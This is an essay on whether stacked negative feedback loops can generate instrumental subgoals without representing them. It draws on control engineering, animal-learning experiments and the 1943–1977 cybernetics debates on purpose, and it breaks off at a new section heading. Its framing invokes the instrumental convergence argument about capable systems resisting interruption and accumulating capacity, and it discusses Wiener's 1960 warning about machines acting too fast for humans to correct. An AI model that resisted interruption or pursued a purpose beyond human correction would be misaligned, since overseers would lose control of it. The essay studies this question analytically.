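# Whether negative feedback loops can generate instrumental subgoals without representing them

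## Feedback loops, instrumental subgoals and what it means to represent one

A negative feedback loop measures a quantity, compares it with a target value and acts to shrink the gap. A thermostat does this for room temperature, cruise control for a car's speed, and the human body for the water content of its blood. Industry depends on such loops. The engineering textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than eleven thousand regulatory controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, 97 percent of which used the same short feedback formula. Engineers also stack loops so that the output of one sets the target of the next.

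In 1943, three founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, proposed that purpose is just negative feedback. But people and animals do more than reduce the gap between their current state and a target. They also store food, collect tools and allies, and avoid whatever might stop them, because doing so helps with many of their other goals. The instrumental convergence argument, a more recent one about artificial intelligence, holds that almost any capable goal-seeking system would do the same. Could a stack of feedback loops serving some metric come to build up capacity or resist interruption when no part of it represents why capacity or survival would help? Or do loops only track their targets, using means that a designer or evolution fixed in advance?

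Much of the disagreement turns on what the words mean, and an example small enough to calculate by hand helps to pin them down.

### One room, one heater

Let x be the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius, d the temperature the room would have with the heating off, and u the number of degrees the heater adds. Then x = u + d. The heater follows the rule u = 9(20 − x), so it adds nine degrees for every degree the room is below 20.

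Here x is the controlled variable, the measured quantity that the loop keeps near a target. The target, 20, is the setpoint, or reference signal. The difference 20 − x is the error. The weather, d, is a disturbance, an outside influence that pushes the controlled variable away from the setpoint. The number 9 is the gain. When the weather turns cold, x falls, the error grows, the heater adds more warmth and x partly recovers. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, the psychologist Richard Marken calls the feedback in a loop negative when the error causes outputs that reduce the error.

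Putting the rule into the first equation gives x = 18 + d/10. With d = 5, the room settles at 18.5 degrees and the heater supplies 13.5. With d = −5, the room settles at 17.5 and the heater supplies 22.5. A ten-degree drop in the weather therefore cools the room by only one degree, whereas with the heater stuck at 13.5 the room would have fallen to 8.5. The textbook chapter *PID Control* derives a general formula in which a gain of K cuts the effect of the disturbance to d/(1 + K), so a higher gain reduces it further. But because real processes respond with a lag, raising the gain can also make them unstable. In a simulated process that Åström and Murray use as an illustration, raising the gain from 1 to 5 cuts the leftover error from 50 to 17 percent of the setpoint, but the process oscillates more as the gain rises and becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

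The same algebra has a less obvious consequence, which Powers, Abbott and colleagues apply to living things in *Perceptual Control Theory*. When the gain is high, the output mirrors the disturbance almost exactly, whatever the controller's inner workings. Someone who logged the heater's output against the weather would find a near-perfect match and might conclude that the heater responds to the weather, even though it has no outdoor thermometer. Powers and colleagues call this the behavioral illusion, and it is a reason to be wary of inferring what a system represents from how it behaves.

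The room in this example never quite reaches 20, because at 20 the error is zero and the heater shuts off. Integral action corrects this by increasing the output for as long as an error persists. Under the new rule, the heating rises by one degree per hour for every degree of error. It stops rising only when x reaches 20, which happens at u = 25 when d = −5 and at u = 15 when d = 5, though neither value of u appears in the rule.

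Åström and Murray give a short proof that this works in general. Suppose the output and the error both settle, with the error at some value other than zero. Then the accumulated error keeps growing, so the output keeps changing, which contradicts the assumption that it settled. The proof requires a steady state to exist, but it doesn't require a formula for the room.

The room may not reach that steady state if the heater is too weak. If the heater can supply at most 24 degrees of warming, it hits that limit when d = −5, which engineers call saturation, and the room stays at 19. The error remains at 1, so the demanded output climbs by a degree every hour indefinitely, which is called windup. Eighteen hours after the heater reaches its limit, the demanded output is 42 degrees. The excess demand doesn't affect the room until the weather turns mild. When d returns to 5, the heater is still at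 full output, and the room overheats to 29. The demand then falls by nine degrees an hour, so the heater takes two hours to begin easing off. Åström and Murray simulate the same effect in a car on cruise control that meets a six-degree slope five seconds into the run. The throttle saturates, and by the time the speed recovers to its setpoint at 25 seconds, the demanded output is more than the engine can deliver. The car overshoots and settles only at 40 seconds.

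When a heater is saturated, more capacity would help, but the loop only increases a number inside the controller. It doesn't close a window or turn on a second heater. The usual engineering repair adds a feedback path that holds the demand close to what the existing heater can supply, instead of raising the supply to meet the demand.

### Where a subgoal comes from

An instrumental subgoal is a state that a system pursues because it contributes to a further goal. Powers and colleagues give the example of a man who presses a button to ring a doorbell, and rings the bell so that his Aunt Mary will open the door. Ringing the bell is the goal of pressing the button and also a means to seeing his aunt.

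The word "because" is the troublesome part of the definition. Suppose the cold room also has a reserve boiler in the cellar, which can add ten degrees, but only if something keeps it hot. Nobody values a hot boiler for itself, so keeping it hot is an instrumental subgoal, and a control system could come to have this subgoal in several ways.

An engineer might add a rule that holds the boiler at 70 degrees whenever the demanded output passes 24. Holding the boiler at that temperature is a built-in means, meaning that a designer or evolution fixed its link to the goal. That link exists in the engineer's head and perhaps in the drawings.

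Alternatively, the controller might flip spare switches at random whenever an error persists, and leave alone any switch whose flipping shrank the error. Eventually it turns on the boiler and keeps it hot. The controller has then found a means by trial, but it stores only the switch's position, with no record of why that position works.

The controller might instead infer the means from a model. It would store the information that a hot boiler warms the room by ten degrees, compute that 24 plus 10 covers the required 25, and fire the boiler for that reason.

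All these systems behave the same way on an ordinary cold night. Each pursues a hot boiler "because" it helps warm the room, but the "because" is true in one system due to an engineer's reasoning, in another due to a history of lucky flips, and in the last due to information the controller is now using.

Nature has many examples of built-in means. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher Samir Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day in response to light. An earlier writer described the goal of this behavior as constant light. Natural selection probably favored it for something correlated with light, such as safety from predators. The plankton track one quantity and benefit through another, and nothing in them has to connect the two. So a feedback loop can serve an instrumental subgoal without representing it, provided that evolution or an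 engineer has linked what the loop tracks to the benefit. It remains open whether loops can generate new subgoals that nobody built in.

The boundaries between these origins are less clear than the boiler example suggests. The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished closed programs, which genes fix, from open programs, which learning can modify. Okasha objects that the genome is poorly described as a program at all, because gene activity depends so heavily on its surroundings. The boundaries remain unclear even without the idea of a program, since the switch-flipping controller found its own means, but somebody built in the rule for which flips to keep.

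### What "represent" can mean

In the weakest sense, a system represents a goal if it carries a target value, such as the 20 on the thermostat's dial. Okasha thinks an inner state of this kind, which the system compares with its actual state before changing that actual state, is the most promising candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common. He stresses that it need not be conscious. Any loop with a stored setpoint represents its own target in this sense, but the thermostat's 20 contains no information about boilers.

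A system may also carry a world model, which is information that can be used to predict how actions will affect the environment. Control engineers distinguish controllers that predict from those that do not. Åström and Murray note that a controller with only proportional and integral terms (the original heater rule and its replacement, added together) does not predict the future. A controller with a derivative term predicts by extending the measurement's recent trend in a straight line. More advanced designs predict the future state from a mathematical model of the process. Simple designs dominate in practice. Åström and Murray report a survey of more than a hundred power-plant units in one Chinese province, in which 94.4 percent of the controllers had no predictive term.

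The narrower sense of "representing a subgoal" mainly at issue here is carrying the information that a particular means serves a particular goal. The review *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* sets a similar condition for goal-directed action, which requires both a representation of the desired outcome and knowledge of what one's action causes in the present circumstances. A system can have a target and a world model without using such information to control what it does. For example, a building's computer might store the 20-degree setpoint and a full thermal model for estimating fuel bills, while a timer fires the boiler. Even without a rich model, a single stored link from "boiler hot" to "room warmer" would be enough if it governed whether the boiler came on.

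Even the simplest thermostat depends on the fact that heating warms rooms, because its positive gain helps only if that is true. One could argue that the plus sign perhaps represents this fact, and so the thermostat contains a link of this sort. But the loop has no way to check whether heating still warms the room, or to change the sign if it doesn't. If the heater is rewired so that it cools, the same rule makes a cold room colder until the machine runs at its limit.

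Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, produced the same failure in live animals. He put 40 hungry young chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup that moved whenever the chick moved. For half of them, the cup moved twice as far as the chick in the same direction, so every step toward the food widened the gap by a step, and only walking away would bring the cup closer. For the other half, it moved half as far as the chick, which made the walk longer. Over ten days of testing, chicks in the reversed condition reached the food on 22 percent of trials when all their visible surroundings moved and 35 percent when only the cup moved. The comparison groups reached it on 94 and 99 percent, respectively. When Hershberger switched the apparatus off, every group succeeded on at least 96 percent of trials, so the birds could still walk to the food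 and wanted to eat. They drove the cup away because the apparatus had reversed the sign of the feedback loop that controlled their approach. The chicks had almost no experience of walking about, and older birds might have learned to walk away from the cup to reach it.

### Cutting the link

The chick experiment suggests a general method, the link-cutting test, in which an experimenter breaks the connection between a means and its goal and watches whether the system stops pursuing the means. Suppose a plumber reroutes the boiler's pipe so that it heats the garden. A controller following the engineer's rule keeps the boiler hot all winter. The switch-flipping controller also keeps it hot, until the persistent error sets off another round of flipping. A controller that infers its means from a model lets the boiler go cold as soon as it receives the information about the pipe, without first having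 to detect that the boiler no longer helps. When the system stops and on what evidence therefore matter as much as whether it stops.

Psychologists who study animal learning have long used two procedures of this kind. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes contingency degradation, in which an animal first learns to press a lever for food and then receives the same food whether or not it presses. Outcome devaluation keeps the link between pressing and food but makes the food less valuable to the animal, for instance by letting it eat its fill. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson turned these procedures into criteria for goal-directed action. As Okasha summarizes them, an action counts as goal-directed rather than habitual only if it is sensitive both to the current value of its outcome and to the causal relation between the action and the outcome.

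*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the classic devaluation experiment from 1981. Christopher Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Away from the lever, they then made the pellets repulsive to some of the rats by following them with injections that caused illness. Back at the lever, these rats pressed less than rats that had eaten the same pellets and suffered the same illness at separate times. No pellets came during this last stage, so the rats could not learn by trying that pressing now led to something nasty. To press less, they had to combine an old link, from lever to pellet, with a new fact about pellets.

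*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 50 students pressed a key for coins, at most once a second. In training, a second with a press paid out 60 percent of the time and a second without one never did. In the test, a press still paid out 60 percent of the time, but not pressing paid out 90 percent of the time, so pressing made coins less likely. The share of seconds with a press fell from 0.88 to 0.36, and from 0.90 to 0.38 for a second key that the students had practiced four times as much. Their beliefs also changed. On a scale from 100 (pressing produces the coins) to −100 (pressing prevents them), the average rating for the less practiced key fell from 45 to −29.

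This is strong evidence that the students were sensitive to the link, but weaker evidence about how. Coins kept arriving throughout the test, so a learner that had no information about causes and merely drifted toward whatever had recently earned coins would also have pressed less. The ratings make that explanation unlikely for people, but most systems can't give ratings. Molinero and colleagues make two further points that apply well beyond their experiment. They reversed the link because, when a means has no downside and still helps a little, the best policy is to continue, so nothing can be concluded from persistence. Also, the students who kept pressing through the test tended to be those who still believed that pressing worked. Failing a link-cutting test may therefore reflect a wrong belief about the link as easily as having no belief about it.

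Practice made no difference to these students, but it did to the mice in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026), which pressed a lever for a flavored drink. One group spent two days on the final training schedule and the other spent seven. The briefly trained mice pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavor they had worked for. They also pressed less when drinks came automatically every 20 seconds and each press restarted the timer. The overtrained mice kept pressing in both situations and lost drinks as a result. The usual interpretation is that their pressing had begun as a means to the drink but no longer depended on that goal.

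Manusky and colleagues then temporarily silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that supports habits, in another set of overtrained mice. These mice were again sensitive to the drink's value and to the new arrangement. It seems that overtrained mice still had the information that pressing led to that drink, but that it had stopped controlling their behavior. A link-cutting test therefore shows whether means-end information controls a behavior, but it cannot show that the system lacks the information.

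Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson found that a single animal can pass the test for one step of a plan and fail it for another. Their rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sucrose solution. The first action was useful only because it made the second one produce sucrose, so it was close to a pure instrumental subgoal. After one pairing of the sucrose with illness, the rats immediately performed the second action less. They performed the first less only if they had tasted the sucrose again since the illness. The researchers take this as a sign that different processes govern the two steps. A result for one step is therefore weak evidence about the step before it.

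Several philosophers and biologists, including Okasha, think Dickinson's causal criterion is too strict, because an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn how its rewards depend on its actions. This is a serious objection to the criterion as a definition of goal-directed action. It matters less here, because the dispute is about the information that a means serves a goal.

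### Means that nobody supplied

The other useful test is for novelty. An experimenter lists the actions that a designer or evolution gave the system, blocks the ones that work, and checks whether the system reaches its goal through an action not on the list.

The idea goes back at least to a comparison the psychologist William James made in 1890, which Marken retells. Iron filings move toward a magnet much as Romeo moves toward Juliet, but a card in front of the magnet stops the filings, while Romeo finds a way over a wall. James wrote that for the lover the end is fixed and "the path may be modified indefinitely". Marken treats this as the mark of control in general, including in thermostats, since any control system varies its output to offset disturbances. The heater does vary how much heat it supplies: 13.5 degrees on one day and 22.5 on another. But climbing a wall is a different kind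 of action from walking. The heater has only one kind of action, so once it is supplying its maximum of 24 degrees, it is as stuck as the filings at the card.

A new route can come from an old rule, so the experimenter's list has to cover rules as well as movements. *Portia* spiders, which hunt other spiders, take long detours around obstacles, even when this means losing sight of the prey. They seem to survey the ground before setting out, which looks like planning. Experiments that Okasha cites traced the performance to a simple rule that sets the direction of each next move from horizontal lines in the spider's field of view.

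Blind search can also pass this test. A controller that flips switches at random may open an air duct its designer had forgotten, and so find a means that nobody had listed, without holding any information about why it works. To distinguish such a find from an inference, the experimenter must then cut the new link between the means and its effect.

Whether an action counts as new also depends on the level at which it is described. Someone at a keyboard has about a hundred keys to press, so in a sense every letter, forged invoice and computer program they could type was among their given actions from the start. But most of these are new if the actions are described as letters, invoices and programs. An experimenter who chooses the description after seeing the result can make almost any system pass or fail.

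## 1943 to 1977: purpose defined as negative feedback, and the objections

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict, from tracking data, where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, writes that the project was not a success, but that it led Wiener to think of purpose as the shrinking of a gap, in this case between the aircraft and the exploding shells. Wiener and Bigelow then worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, who had worked at Harvard with Walter Cannon, a pioneer in the study of how bodies keep their internal conditions steady. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a seven-page paper, extended this idea of purpose to machines, animals and people.

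They start by limiting what the investigator studies to an object's output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning any outside event that changes the object. The investigator ignores the object's inner structure. A torpedo and a cat have almost nothing in common inside, but they may do comparable things, and a vocabulary limited to inputs and outputs can describe both.

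### Torpedoes, clocks and snakes

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behavior as any change of an object relative to its surroundings. This covers nearly everything that happens, so the paper divides behavior using four questions, going on to the next only when the answer is yes.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
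| Can an observer interpret the behavior as the pursuit of a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a clock |
| Do signals from the goal correct the behavior along the way? | Feedback, or "teleological" | Non-feedback: a snake's strike |
| Does the object act on where the goal is going to be? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

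A goal, in this scheme, is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that defining purpose by what an observer can interpret as a goal is vague. They defend the notion by pointing to voluntary action, in which a person drinking from a glass chooses the goal and the muscle movements follow automatically. Most machines have no comparable goal. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock's hands don't move toward any final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. The torpedo differs from both because its own mechanism steers it toward the target.

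A snake strikes at a frog so fast that a signal from its eye could not reach its muscles in time to change the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore place the strike outside feedback behavior, although they also write that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reconciles the two statements by distinguishing a signal that starts a movement, as the sight of the frog does, from signals that keep correcting it, which the strike lacks.

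Teleology traditionally meant explaining things by their ends, and it had a bad reputation because it seemed to require a future goal to cause a present movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues keep the word but narrow it to purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback. The error that steers a torpedo exists in the present, so nothing has to act backward in time.

Their analogy between animals and machines also produced a hypothesis that physiologists could test, which made it useful to science whether or not it works as a definition of purpose. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly, and swing more and more widely from side to side. Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients moved like this, and Rosenblueth immediately knew of some. People with damage to the cerebellum can sit still, but when they lift a glass of water, their hand swings more and more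 widely as it nears the mouth. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in voluntary movement.

### What the cat has to know

Prediction is the only place in the classification where anything like a world model comes in. Suppose a mouse is five meters due north of a cat and runs east at three meters per second, while the cat runs at five. A cat that always heads for the mouse's present position follows a curve and catches it after about 1.56 seconds. A cat that heads for the point 3.75 meters east of where the mouse began meets it there after 1.25 seconds. To choose that point in advance, the cat needs the mouse's velocity, its own speed and the assumption that the mouse will keep going. This is a very small model, but it does predict an effect of the cat's own action. (From 1970, engineers and others would argue about whether every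 good regulator must contain a model.)

An observer who sees only inputs and outputs may not be able to tell that the cat has such a model. On the faster course, the cat moves east exactly as quickly as the mouse does, so the mouse stays due north of it. A simpler cat whose setpoint was that compass bearing would run the same line without predicting anything, because it would turn whenever the mouse drifted from due north. The observer could tell the two apart by letting the mouse run behind a sofa. The predicting cat can still run to the meeting point, but the simpler one can't correct its course without seeing the mouse.

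Rosenblueth and colleagues also rank predictions by order. The cat foresees only the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order. They suspect that a rat or a dog cannot manage the third or fourth order, and that this may be part of what separates people from other mammals. They attribute the limit to the internal organization of the nervous system, which their method set aside at the start.

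These orders are based on the number of paths, though, and don't measure planning. An archer ranks high for what happens between drawing the bow and hitting the target, but the scheme doesn't cover making the bow or packing spare arrows. Each behavior has one goal, and none of the four questions is about whether the object pursues that goal as a means to another.

Ralph Barton Perry, a Harvard philosopher whom Wiener knew from his student days, had noticed this gap in 1917. His *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* provisionally defines an action as purposeful when its agreement with the agent's expectation determines it. According to Nahas, Perry considered thermostats and other systems that restore an equilibrium, and found that "in order to" added nothing to the description, since the system responds to changes in its environment by a constant law. Perry thought that talk of means and ends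 becomes meaningful only with learning, when one tendency keeps the animal trying and determines what counts as success, while another, the particular action, stays in use because it succeeded. In the example of the cold room and its reserve boiler, this distinction separates the engineer's rule from the controller that flips switches until something works. Machines of the second kind arrived a few years after the 1943 paper, when the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built one.

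### The exchange of 1950

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) observed that if behavior is any change relative to the surroundings, then a motionless object is behaving when other things move around it. He also pointed out that Rosenblueth and colleagues used "correlation" only once and never defined it. In ordinary speech, it means only that things stand in some relation to each other. A clock that happens to run down at midnight would then have reached a final condition correlated in time with another event, and so would seem to have a goal after all. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless process without implicitly relying on human purposes.

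Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year, this time without Bigelow. They still insisted that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act" (quoted in Nahas), not from a study of the thing that acts. *The Engineering of Purpose* reproduces the reply's best-known example, a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a person drove the car or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it.

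The reply also allowed that passive behavior can be purposeful, such as the turning of a compass needle or the spin of a weighted roulette wheel. This concession weakened the 1943 account, which had used the roulette wheel as its example of a machine designed for purposelessness and had excluded compass needles by its energy criterion.

In a rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some difficulties and that he had owed his readers his own account of purpose. His new account required a desire for something and a belief that the behavior would help bring it about, neither of which had to be conscious. Taylor explained that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

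The car example supports each side up to a point. During the chase, an observer may be unable to tell whether a person or a mechanism is steering. But if the fuel runs low, a human driver may let the man get farther ahead while refueling, in order to continue the chase. A mechanism that only steers toward the man keeps going until the engine stops. An engineer could add a rule that sends the car to a filling station whenever the tank is a quarter full. The two cars would then look alike again, until a radio announcement that the station had no fuel, after which a human driver might go elsewhere. Rosenblueth and Wiener were therefore right that an outside observer can learn a great deal, provided the observer arranges the right events. But their classification had no category for the detour for fuel, which is the part that involves a subgoal.

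Taylor's belief condition nearly requires a system to have the information that its means serves its goal. This seems too strict for purpose in general, since it would exclude most of what biologists call goal-directed, but it is about right as a condition for representing a subgoal.

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, complained that the critics had attacked the black-box method and the use of the word "teleological", while both sides accepted the concept of feedback itself without examining it. An observer can at least test for feedback from outside, by moving the target after the torpedo has left and watching whether the torpedo turns. Some still defended the feedback view, including Falk (1981), whose *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution* argues against Taylor that negative feedback does explain what purposiveness is, and that evolution explains how natural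 feedback systems became adapted. Falk denies that evolution, the process that fits an animal's means to its needs, is itself a negative feedback system or has a purpose.

### Goals that are missing, and too many goals

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further difficulties. One is that if a goal is a relation to some object, it is unclear what the goal could be when the object doesn't exist. Perry had already described a person searching for a pin where there is none. Okasha's example is a salmon swimming to a home stream that has dried up. No signals can come from a pin or a stream that isn't there, so feedback from the goal cannot make the search purposeful.

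The other difficulty is that the same behavior fits several goals. A torpedo that homes in on propeller noise approaches the noise, the propeller, the ship and the crew at the same rate, so an observer cannot tell from its path which of them is its goal.

A defender of the 1943 method can answer both points with experiments. Perry suggested that the pin is a hypothetical object that would complete the search if it existed. The searcher's goal is then whatever would end the search, and an experimenter can identify it by dropping various objects on the carpet. Similarly, towing a loudspeaker far behind the ship would separate the noise from the propeller. Okasha allows that appeals to hypothetical behavior may help, but thinks it better to stop pretending to rely only on outside observation.

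Recent biology makes the experimental answer look less secure, because what ends an activity is often not its goal. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that living things start and stop goal-directed actions in response to markers, physical signs that reliably go with the things that matter. The goal of eating is to nourish the body's tissues, but nutrients commonly take hours to get there, and an animal that kept eating until they arrived would badly overeat. The stretching of the stomach, along with several hormones, helps to end the meal sooner, so defining a goal as whatever ends an activity would make a stretched stomach the goal of eating.

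Blood clotting works in a similar way. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, have no receptor for injury. They respond to a repeated sequence of three amino acids on collagen, a protein that a wound normally exposes. When a fatty deposit in an artery presents the same sequence without a wound, platelets may still form a clot and block the artery. They in effect fail a link-cutting test, because they respond to the sequence even when disease has separated it from injury.

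Hill and colleagues call such a clot a mistake, and they think the possibility of such mistakes is central to goal-directedness. They judge an action correct or mistaken by whether it is effective in the organism's environment, so they can identify the goal of clotting without finding a representation of it. This answers Scheffler's puzzle about the absent object quite well, because a search for something that isn't there can still be directed by the marker that started it. But the standard of success then comes from the life of the whole organism, and no part of the platelet has to contain it.

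When a system has a stored setpoint, looking inside gives a more direct answer. A thermostat can be set to 20 degrees even if the heater is too weak to warm the room that much, and 20 degrees is the only target it stores. Inspection therefore solves the problems of both missing and surplus goals, but it requires giving up the rule that the investigator must not look inside. It also identifies only the quantity the loop tracks. Someone who took the torpedo apart would find circuits that compare the loudness of sounds but nothing that refers to ships.

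### The marble in the bowl

In 1977, the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to keep defining goals in terms of behavior. On his account, a goal-directed system shows plasticity (it can reach its goal by different paths or from different starting points) and persistence (it adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal). His standard example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90 percent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that depend on the current concentration.

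A marble in a bowl also passes both tests. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and if somebody pushes it away, it rolls back. Nagel did not want to attribute goals to marbles, so he added that the variables governing the system must be independent, meaning the value of one at a given moment doesn't fix the value of another.

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries several readings of this condition and finds a counterexample to each. If two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity acts on the weight while temperature changes the length of the band. If the system must have two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. If the restoring forces must be independent of the disturbances, the blood itself fails, because a good regulator's response matches the disturbance.

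Nagel's last version allowed two quantities to match if the system itself brings about the match. His example was the steam-engine governor, in which two spinning weights swing outward as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam. Disconnecting the governor removes any fixed relation between the engine's speed and the position of the weights. Bedau answers that smashing the bowl likewise removes what pushes the marble back to the middle, so the marble qualifies again.

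The 1943 paper contained a better defense than any of these. A displaced marble only gives back the energy of the push that moved it, so its behavior is passive and the question of purpose never arises, whereas a heater burns its own fuel. Rosenblueth and Wiener gave up this defense when they admitted the compass needle. It would have been incomplete anyway, because a candle flame also burns a store of fuel and recovers its height after a draft. The flame also has something like an adjustable setpoint, since a longer wick makes it taller. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes a very similar adjustment in a flush toilet's tank, where moving the float along its link changes the level at which the water stops.

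The obvious difference is that somebody wants the water at that level. Bedau concludes that attempts like Nagel's fail because they try to leave value out, and so miss a real goal's connection with some good. Okasha suspects instead that people sort the cases by how much each reminds them of somebody trying to do something. He adds that persistence and plasticity describe human purposes poorly, because people often lose interest halfway or change their minds. Either way, a marble can reach the same end by several paths, so doing this is weak evidence that a system has any information about means.

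### Mayr's programs

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr declared in 1974 that the problem of teleology was solved. He adopted the term "teleonomy", which the biologist Colin Pittendrigh had coined in 1958 for goal-directedness that does not imply future causes. For Mayr, a process is teleonomic when it has an endpoint and is directed by a program, chiefly a genetic one produced by natural selection. A salmon's journey home is an example. The program exists before the fish sets out, so again no future cause is needed. Mayr accepted that negative feedback can make such a process more precise, but denied that feedback is what defines it. His account fits the striking snake better than the feedback account does, because a program can start a movement that nothing corrects afterward.

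The two accounts can also be combined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), biologists who adopted the cybernetic view used feedback mechanisms to explain how organisms reach their ends, and natural selection to explain why organisms have those mechanisms. Explicit cybernetic accounts have since fallen out of favor. In the most similar current theories, a part has a function when it helps maintain the organized system that in turn maintains it, as when the heart supplies itself with blood.

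Nagel objected that if a program were enough to make a process goal-directed, a knee jerk would count. He also objected that nobody can observe the program, so people must be judging by something else when they call a process goal-directed. Okasha finds this second objection unconvincing, because how people recognize a thing may differ from what makes it that thing. Okasha's own doubt about genetic programs is a stronger objection. The best fix is to replace the program with an inner representation of the endpoint. This works for some animal behavior but is harder to apply to a tadpole turning into a frog, because the genes themselves would have to represent the adult form.

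Even if Mayr's account were right, it would not settle the question about subgoals. A program can list steps in the right order without including any information about what each step is for, just as a recipe can include resting the dough without giving the reason. Mayr's account is a good theory of where built-in means come from, but new means would have to enter through his open programs, a notion that Nagel found obscure.

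### Does the plankton have a subgoal?

The philosopher Larry Wright introduced the light-tracking plankton to this debate in 1973 to distinguish an activity's goal from its function. He noted that an experimenter could move artificial lamps around to establish that the plankton's goal was constant light. He thought the behavior's function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. On Wright's general analysis, a thing's function is the result that explains why the thing is there. Goals are narrower, since only activities and the organisms that perform them have goals. As Okasha notes, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

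Okasha corrects the biology by replacing oxygen with something like safety from predators, but Wright's distinction still holds. Okasha is more doubtful about Wright's further claim that a function might be a later consequence of reaching the goal. If steady light led to safety and safety helped the animals survive, then steady light also helped them survive, and which of the two to call the function is partly a matter of convention.

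What counts as the means in this example depends on how dim light is related to safety. If the predators hunt by sight, dim water protects the plankton directly, and staying in dim light is a means to safety. If light and danger merely vary together, the plankton become safe by changing depth, and the light is only their signal to stop. The light is then a marker, in Hill and colleagues' sense, and holding it constant with a lamp would not protect them.

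The plankton do pursue a level of light, and because of natural selection, they do so because it helps. It is doubtful whether it helps with any further goal of theirs. Evolutionary biologists routinely treat survival and reproduction as an organism's overall goal, with feeding and mating as intermediate goals, and in that sense the plankton have a subgoal. Nahas gives a philosophical reason for this usage. He argues that purposes must belong to an agent, that organisms are agents because they pursue a way of life, and that the 1943 definition leaves this out because it models organisms on machines. He draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who accused the cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out. On Nahas's view, survival is a plankton's own goal in a way that sinking a ship is never a torpedo's.

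Jonas's distinction also counts against calling the light level a subgoal. The plankton carry out the task of keeping to a level of light, and this serves their safety. By Wright's own test with the lamps, safety is not one of their goals, because they will follow a lamp toward danger as readily as away from it. Their goal therefore has a benefit but is not subordinate to another goal. Calling the light level a subgoal is harmless if the word only records why selection favored the behavior. It is misleading if it makes readers expect the plankton to abandon the light when it stops helping, or to find some other way of staying safe. Selection might well remove the habit over many generations under misleading lamps, so a lineage can respond to the link between light and safety even though none of its members can detect it.

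### Wiener's warning of 1960

Engineers build the link between means and end into a machine, much as selection builds it into plankton, and they can get it wrong. In a 1960 article on the consequences of automation, Wiener warned that if people use a machine that acts too quickly and irrevocably for them to interfere effectively once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In *Cybernetics*, whose second edition appeared the following year, he wrote that the social dangers of automata had "risen well above the horizon".

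The problem resembles the snake's in the 1943 paper. The snake cannot correct its strike because signals travel too slowly through its nerves, and in Wiener's warning the human supervisors learn too late what the machine is doing. The feedback loops inside the machine may work perfectly, but the larger loop, from its effects through human judgment and back to its controls, is open. A badly chosen setpoint and enough speed are all it takes for the machine to be dangerous. It does not need a subgoal of avoiding interruption, or any information about the people who might want to interrupt it.

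## 1947 to 1960: Ashby's machines that change their own feedback

In 1960 Wiener warned about machines whose feedback loops work perfectly toward the wrong target. More than a decade earlier, the psychiatrist Ross Ashby was thinking about how an animal acquires a suitable loop. A kitten meeting a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it or dab at it with a paw. Later the kitten sits where the fire warms but does not burn it. Its genes did not specify that behavior in detail. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked what sort of mechanism changes in this way, and why the change is usually for the better.

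The parts of such a mechanism don't have to understand the improvement. When an engine driver closes the throttle at a red light and opens it at a green one, the movements are produced by nerve cells that, as Ashby put it, "can form no conception" of a train or an accident. If the driver moves to the other side of the cab, bending the elbow opens the throttle instead of closing it, so no single cell's activity is correct or incorrect by itself. Ashby needed a process that would arrange the parts well even though none of them held any information about the arrangement's purpose.

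### A loop that rewires another loop

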